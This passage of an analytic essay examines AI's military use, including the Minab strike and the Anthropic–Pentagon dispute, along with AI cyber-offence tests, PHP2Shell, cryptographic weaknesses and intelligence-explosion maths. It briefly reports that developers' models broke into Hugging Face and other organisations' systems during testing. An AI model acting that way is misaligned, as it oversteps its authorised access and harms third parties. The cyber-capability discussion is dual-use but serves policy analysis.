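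Daniel Drezner, by contrast, argues that technologies driven by private companies spread quickly and narrow military gaps, and Michael Horowitz has described a similar possibility for AI. Ukraine's drones seem to support this view, because Ukraine is not among the leading AI powers. Ding and Dafoe could reply that a country may master one application without being able to spread the technology through all its forces, as Russia did with electric mines.

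### Has AI moved faster than electricity?

The use of AI for targeting in the war on Iran is compatible with the claim that military effects come late, because AI took roughly as long as radio to reach this stage. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. A landmark came in 2012, when a University of Toronto team trained a network that recognised images much better than earlier systems (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, *AI and International Security*, 2026). The war began fourteen years later. Navies first used radio in war sixteen years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Language models have moved faster, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and American defence agencies were using Claude by 2024.

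Early use in one task does not contradict the theory, which concerns the *most consequential* effects. Minab even fits the theory. The targeting software was new, but it drew on a database that had not received an analyst's corrections, and staff had no shared understanding of what the software checked. Ding and Dafoe would expect problems like these to take the longest to fix.

Ding and Dafoe's estimate that AI will have its full military effect around the 2050s is less precise than it sounds. It adds about forty years to the early 2010s, which is roughly how long American factories took to gain from electricity and the British navy took to adopt electric gun-firing widely. But they also say that military electrification as a whole finished during the Second World War, some seventy years after the first industrial dynamos. Adding seventy years instead would put AI's full military effect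 around 2080.

The estimate could also be much too late. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did. Unlike electricity, AI may also speed up the research that produces the complementary inventions. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, navies would then face a century's worth of progress in detection, while submarines designed for today's sensors were still entering service. This is a thought experiment about AI's research ability, and AI-assisted targeting provides little evidence for it.

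Changes in military budgets, training and organisation would be a better test. If armed forces rebuild themselves around AI by the mid-2030s, Ding and Dafoe will have been wrong about timing. If countries with weak AI industries then do just as well as those with strong ones, Ding and Dafoe will also have been wrong about the importance of industry.

### Does competition bring military use first?

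A hospital compares an AI system with its current methods and pays damages if the system fails. An army has to compare itself with its enemy, so a flawed targeting system may seem worth using if it lets the army strike before the enemy can respond, as the United States aimed to do on 28 February. Much of the harm from mistakes also falls on foreign civilians, who can rarely sue. And because each side has to guess what its rival has adopted, fear can speed up adoption without any evidence. If this argument is right, armed forces will accept less reliable AI than civilian institutions would.

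American policy in 2026 fits the argument. In January, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", in a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military targeting is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption in safety-critical work will lag decades behind capability. Choosing what to bomb is among the most safety-critical tasks, and language models were being used in that work within a few years of their invention.

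However, competition did not make the capability itself arrive sooner. Claude was a commercial product before it was a military one, and people used AI to draft emails before they used it to rank targets. The argument is therefore only that AI will influence who lives and dies in war before civilian institutions trust it with comparably grave decisions.

Slow procurement is one reason to doubt that AI will change military power quickly. The Defense Department took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, and the department's ships and aircraft stay in service for decades. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on whether armed forces can absorb it. He compared a force that can't to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". These are much stronger reasons to doubt a quick reorganisation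 of the armed forces than the quick adoption of new software, which can spread through a headquarters in months.

Commanders have a selfish reason to keep autonomous weapons under close control. Enemies try to deceive these systems, as Russian forces do with camouflage, and a drone that picks the wrong target may hit its own side. Commanders have less reason to be cautious about planning software, whose errors may kill people hundreds of miles away and go unnoticed at headquarters.

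Military law should slow adoption as well, since attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But the law can prevent a wrongful attack only if someone is assigned to check the target and has time to do it. At Minab, the law's main effect so far has been a finding seven months later. Competition therefore seems most likely to speed the adoption of software for faster staff work, where mistakes do the user little harm and installation is quick.

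### Human control when decisions are fast

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts this, but the school was still hit. A person's final approval gives little protection if that person sees only what the software shows.

Real control would require time and an independent source of information. If a checker needs one hour to compare a proposed target with recent satellite images and public websites, a thousand targets would take 1,000 hours, or a forty-hour week for 25 people. Central Command's civilian-protection team had ten members before the cuts and would have needed two and a half weeks. Its one remaining member would need 25 weeks. Less checking would let more errors through, since even if 99% of the entries in a database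 are right, a list of a thousand contains about ten errors.

The need for speed is a poor excuse for misidentifying a building. The Minab school had stood behind its own wall for years, and checkers could have corrected its entry long before the war. But a missile launcher may be gone within minutes, so people have to control attacks on moving targets mainly by setting limits in advance, such as the area a weapon may search, how long it may search and what kinds of object it may attack.

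Armed forces could also state in writing which checks the software performs and which remain with staff. This would take little effort and would address the misunderstanding that officials described at Central Command. Palantir's new function shows that AI can help with checking too. But the function could make staff rely on the software even more, so someone would have to measure how many errors it misses.

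Congress has considered a broader rule, which Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill, to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If such a rule requires only that a person make the final decision, the Minab strike would probably have complied.

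### The talks on autonomous weapons

International talks focus on weapons that can select and attack a target without a person making the final decision. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, after a week of meetings in Geneva, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons by 2028. Big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had opposed stronger terms, and the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

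The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. The compromise kept the two-year deadline but dropped the word "negotiate", which some delegations rejected. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

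Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states can merely regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That distinction could be useful even without a treaty, because a state could adopt it in its own rules. But a pact limited to weapons that make the final decision would not cover Maven, so the main international talks largely leave out the form of military AI already in large-scale use.

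### May a supplier limit military use?

Civilian companies have some influence over how the armed forces fight because the armed forces depend on them. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

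On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. The war with Iran began the next day. Anthropic's two restrictions on the use of Claude would not have kept it out of Maven, because people still approved the strikes.

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for decisions in war, while a company is not. A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology also creates an operational risk even if it means no harm, as the America First Policy Institute (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*) argued in a brief to the court. In Anthropic's favour, a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. The Pentagon can also buy from someone else,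 and Anthropic offered to help it switch.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's public criticism, and that the statute at issue did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The court noted that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce its limits by technical means. It also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

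On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, while the law in the California case refers to sabotage by an "adversary". The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation whatever the motive, and found no retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On the majority's reading, the government could designate any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who does not pay.

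Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

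The rulings concern how the government may punish or exclude a supplier, and they still allow limits that both sides accept. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its terms may be looser than Anthropic's, but the Pentagon seems able to accept limits on the same subjects. Contract terms are still a fragile safeguard, since the next supplier can offer a contract with fewer limits. A law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

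## Dangerous capabilities that come before broad economic change

One reason serious harm from AI could arrive before its largest benefits is that criminals can start using it more easily than large institutions can. An army has to fit AI into its headquarters, contracts and chain of command, while a criminal who wants to break into a company's network needs little more than a capable model and some patience.

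Jones argues that the weak links that delay the gains from AI may also speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. In the ten-task firm, with σ at 0.5 and each task producing 10 units, the firm's output is 1. If AI makes one task ten times as productive, the firm's output rises to 1.10. If an attacker cuts that task's output to a tenth of its original level, the firm's output falls to 0.53, and if the attacker stops the task altogether, the firm produces nothing. Jones gives the example of a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

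Attackers can also choose their targets. Suppose a company has 100 computers connected to the internet, and each has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one computer has one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Now suppose the company gives an AI system a job with 100 steps, such as closing its annual accounts, and the system gets each step right 99% of the time. It finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time.

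An attack also has several steps, since an intruder who gets into one computer still has to reach something valuable. But attackers can tolerate frequent failure. A method that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, whereas an accounts department would not keep software that failed 70% of the time. Attackers lose much of this advantage if defenders notice the failed attempts and respond.

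An AI system can have dangerous capabilities without being AGI under any definition. A model that has no memory of last week's work can still be excellent at breaking into computers, because a program can check whether each attempt succeeds during training. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on what AI can do, and changes in workforce policy on observed labour market effects. That advice makes sense if dangerous capabilities may come before broad economic change.

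### Britain's test networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its tests include "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It failed on *Cooling Tower*, which simulates an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos solved *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. These networks were easier targets than a well-run company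 because, as AISI acknowledges, nobody was defending them and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, *Zero Energy*, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It did not plant a route for an attacker to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

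GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which would not deter an organised criminal group.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. The network was small and had no cloud services, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But no human expert steered the models. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break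 into some British company networks on their own.

The jump from no successes to a perfect record also exaggerates how suddenly the models improved, because a range mostly records whether a model reached the goal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, with challenges at several levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any at the highest level.

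In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task models could finish was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded that trend too. The February figure is close to METR's doubling time for software tasks in general, so hacking skill grew about as fast as ordinary programming skill, at least until early 2026. If cyber harm comes before broad economic change, the likelier reason is that attackers have less to reorganise before they can use a new capability.

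Some attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But criminals attacked governments long before language models existed, so the list does not show how many of these attacks AI made possible.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that in some setups could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

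A PHP developer saw signs of one of the flaws in 2024. According to *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on which to use. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026, and by 11 August its researchers had shown that the flaw could be exploited. OpenAI independently pointed to the same cause that day.

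The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that Calif's researchers used an AI model but a person decided where to look (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*). Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs had gone unrepaired because researchers thought nobody could exploit them. PHP is therefore a better example of AI finding a way to exploit a known weakness than of AI finding a weakness alone.

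The repair took 71 days from Calif's report. Its release went badly because details leaked, Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and another company released repaired software before the official date. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempted attacks as early as 17 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

Nearly a week after the flaws became public, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 32.5 million PHP services running vulnerable versions and 11.2 million running fixed ones. The count is rough because more than 60 million other services do not show their version, and some operators install the fixes without changing the version number. Many servers still ran PHP 7.4, whose last regular update came four years earlier.

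Despite the many open targets, ITPro reported three weeks after the fix that there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Experts told ITPro that the attack was much harder to carry out on a live system than in a demonstration. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

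The precautions themselves caused disruption. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline, and Australia's cyber agency shut down the site that carried its advice on the flaws. These precautions may also be part of the reason few break-ins followed.

Quiet theft is harder to rule out than mass exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* reports that one version of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a program behind, and that thieves often use stolen passwords weeks later. The article describes an intruder who entered a network affiliated with the US government through its firewall and then went after its user accounts. By November, AI had helped expose a weakness in much of the web, but the known harm was small and targeted.

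### Weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, so AI that is good at mathematics can threaten them. In July 2026 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

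On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and spies on foreign ones, had called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

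PHP's maintainers could fix its flaws by changing some code. When the weakness is in an algorithm's mathematics, everyone who relies on the algorithm has to switch to another. Suitable replacements exist, because governments and companies had already begun moving to "post-quantum" standards, which the new findings do not affect. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying in July that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

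If AI finds weaknesses in the encryption of messages, switching to another algorithm will protect only new messages, since an attacker may have recorded old ones. The mathematical ability that finds such weaknesses also produces proofs, but a new theorem may take decades to help a factory, while a broken algorithm creates work for every bank that uses it.

### Biology

The claim that harm comes early is weaker for biology than for hacking. A hacker's work happens on a computer, where a model can do all of it, but someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen would need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. These are weak links that could delay biological harm, just as nursing and wiring could delay faster economic growth.

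Researchers try to measure *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A model's score on biology questions is a poor substitute, because knowing a procedure is different from being able to carry it out. A good trial would randomly assign novices to work with AI or with only internet search, then compare how many people in each group complete harmless laboratory tasks. If both groups failed at the same practical steps, AI would have added little. That finding would go out of date as models improved, and it would be weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills.

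AI models built specifically for biology pose a separate problem, since their users are mostly specialists. In October 2026 AISI published a study of protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. The filtering worked with little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. The institute also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Restricting access to a tool protects less if an agent can rebuild it.

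Defence is also slower in biology. A software company can send a fix around the world in minutes, while a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute. A biological attack could therefore deserve more preparation than a cyberattack even if it were much less likely.

### When defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models, and often get them first. In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the company promised not to release the model to the public, but let technology vendors use it to find and fix bugs through Project Glasswing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that officials in two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help identify and fix more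 than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

Defenders have an advantage over attackers because fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker at once. If defenders can search a program thoroughly before attackers get comparable tools, AI could leave the program safer than it was. Over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argued in August that they had only months to use this advantage, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called it the "defenders' window", Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Some of these companies sell the tools that defenders would buy, so their claim of urgency calls for some caution, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

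Defenders have the advantage if, after getting a new capability, they can find a flaw in their system, repair it and install the repair before attackers get the same capability. Early access gives more time only to the defenders who receive it. Vendors are in the best position to use it, because one repair can protect all their customers. A hospital or a water company usually has to wait for the vendor and then find someone to install the repair.

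Finding flaws used to take much of the time in *R*, and AI has shortened that part most, so repair is now the bottleneck. According to @IT, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and late October and also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helped to check reports, but people still decided which ones mattered and how to fix them. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blamed the long delay on slow decision-making and too few resources. Similar organisational problems delay the economic benefits of AI.

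*R* never ends on a system that nobody updates. PHP's maintainers took the unusual step of publishing repaired source code for version 7.4, but that helps only if somebody installs it. Head starts do not help these systems, and any flaw that AI finds in them stays open to attackers. The NCSC tells organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses.

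### Who gets a new capability first

At present AI companies mostly decide who can use their models' dangerous capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to develop working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A company choosing testers will naturally favour large software firms, which can repair the most code, but criminals can choose smaller targets. In April the British business secretary, Liz Kendall, warned companies of every size that "attackers go where defences are weakest", as Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*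 reports.

AI models can be dangerous before their developers give them to outside testers. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that four versions of Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. A rule about who may use a dangerous model therefore also has to cover the developer's own testing.

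Telling a government first has a different drawback, because an intelligence agency can use a weakness that others haven't repaired. Early notice therefore protects the public only if the agency passes the warning on. In the cryptography case, the NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government had known. A legal limit on how long an agency may keep such a weakness secret would be useful, with exceptions that a court or parliamentary committee could review.

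Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to look at how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans included no timetable and no obligations for AI developers.

### How long defenders need

Defenders need anywhere from hours to years to prepare. The NCSC wants organisations to install fixes within hours, and PHP's developers needed ten weeks to produce one. Even two companies with very large security budgets don't expect to finish replacing their cryptography until the first half of 2027. The same head start for every capability would be too long for some dangers and far too short for others. It would be better to base each head start on the slowest step defenders have to complete. Delaying release is one way to provide that time.

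*Open-weight* models put an upper limit on that time. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved, and nobody can recall it. In July 2026 AISI found that the best recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute warned that the July result does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but Haigh of the NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

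With a lag of 4 to 6 months, the 71 days that PHP's developers took would use up roughly 40% to 60% of the head start before any website had installed the repair. Paying for more maintainers would speed up repairs, as would deciding in advance who can choose between competing ones. The PHP Foundation is changing its procedures to allow majority votes.

Neither change would help a clinic whose software no longer gets updates. Governments could require hospitals and water companies to retire unsupported systems by a fixed date and help the poorer ones pay for replacements. They could do this without knowing whether the lag was four months or ten, because those systems are already exposed to current models.

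## AI that speeds up AI research and then industry

How much time defenders have depends on how fast AI improves. An open model six months behind the best closed one is modestly behind today, but the same lag would leave it far behind if progress were ten times faster. The most likely cause of such a speedup would be AI taking over the research that improves AI.

I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

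Good's premise about design is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. He compared the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people improve today's AI together, so a machine could meet his definition and still do less research than all of them combined. Running many copies of the machine answers most of this objection. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 to do a working day's worth of research. That gives 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than current ones, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity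 for research.

Even if machines can be copied and each can design a better one, progress could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong, and economists now treat whether it would as an empirical question.

The loop could also start long before any machine is ultraintelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, from a little help to full automation. A company that announces recursive self-improvement may mean only that AI is giving its researchers a little help.

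### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill split Good's loop into three in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories.

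| Loop | Main delay each time round | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to improve before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

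The delays suggest that the software loop will start first and the chip production loop last. The difficulty of automating each kind of work suggests the same order. AI companies own the data on their own workflows and can test most software changes on a computer. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on specialists who pass on their knowledge in person. Building factories requires capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

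The software loop would start first but is the least likely to sustain itself, because new software ideas get harder to find. Twice as many robots, by contrast, can build roughly twice as many robots. Forethought therefore describes one scenario in which the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, and the acceleration comes slowly, once robots are building factories. AI research would still change before industry in that scenario, but the acceleration would begin in industry. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war.

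### When the software loop accelerates

The strength of the software loop depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is software quality and *R* is cumulative research effort, *S* is proportional to *R* raised to the power *r*.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets the chips do twice as much research, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. The percentage growth of *R* is then proportional to *S*/*R*. Since *R* is proportional to *S*^(1/r), and *S* grows *r* times as fast as *R* in percentage terms,

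growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of *S* multiplies this growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). With *r* = 1.2, the multiplier is 1.12, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. With *r* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.74, so each doubling takes about 35% more time. The table starts from an estimate used by Chan and colleagues that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

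| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 1.6 months | 2 years 4 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. But for the first thousandfold improvement, how far *r* falls below 1 matters more than which side of 1 it is on. An *r* of 1 gives steady exponential growth, which most people would find alarmingly fast.

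With *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 41 months, after which software in the model becomes infinitely good. The model must break down before then. Ord points to the *generation time*, the time AI needs to complete one round of the loop. Progress can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least three months, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite at a fixed date.

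A tenfold acceleration is a more useful prediction than an infinite one. With *r* = 1.2, the formula predicts this after about three years, once software has improved a millionfold. Chan and colleagues use other estimates, in which *r* is about 1.4 and extra researchers add more to the pace of progress. With these, a tenfold acceleration takes about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Both calculations start when AI can do all the research, and neither includes the jump in research effort that millions of new AI researchers might cause on the first day.

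### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of results by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures results mainly by how fast the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score has fallen, and effort by how fast laboratories have added staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms) and staff about 2.4-fold (0.86), which gives an *r* of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

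Others have estimated *r* for different fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Forethought uses 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Of these, only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1, starting at 1.07.

The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Laboratories bought far more chips in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from computing power, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, and it is hard to know which neighbouring fields to include.

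Another problem is that *r* treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If only quantity mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do delay the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the number of AI researchers.

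Both conditions hold on Tadepalli's central estimates. Efficiency barely passes at 1.07, and capability passes comfortably at 3.45, where 1 is enough. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random across the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The capability figure uses METR's time horizons, and its weakness is that it assumes research work is spread across short and long tasks in the same way as METR's test suite. METR chose those tasks to test models, not to represent researchers' work.

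The estimates are too close to 1 to settle whether software alone would produce an explosion, but they are evidence against treating one as either certain or impossible.

### Computing power, stubborn tasks and physical limits

A million AI researchers would still have to share the chips on which they run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the two are poor substitutes, it could do so only if existing ideas make new ones so much easier to find that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. If they are good substitutes, an explosion looks possible. Published estimates cover almost the whole range, from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

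The main reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments and extrapolate, as they already do when they predict a large model's performance from a series of small ones. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether this method will keep working as models grow. Scarce computing power could also weaken the loop without stopping it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in a note on Anthropic's productivity. In this formula, the pace of progress equals research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With the number of chips fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour would then speed up research about 13 times. But the same formula lowers *r*. If an estimate of 1.89 had ignored computing power altogether, multiplying it by 0.55 would reduce it to 1.04.

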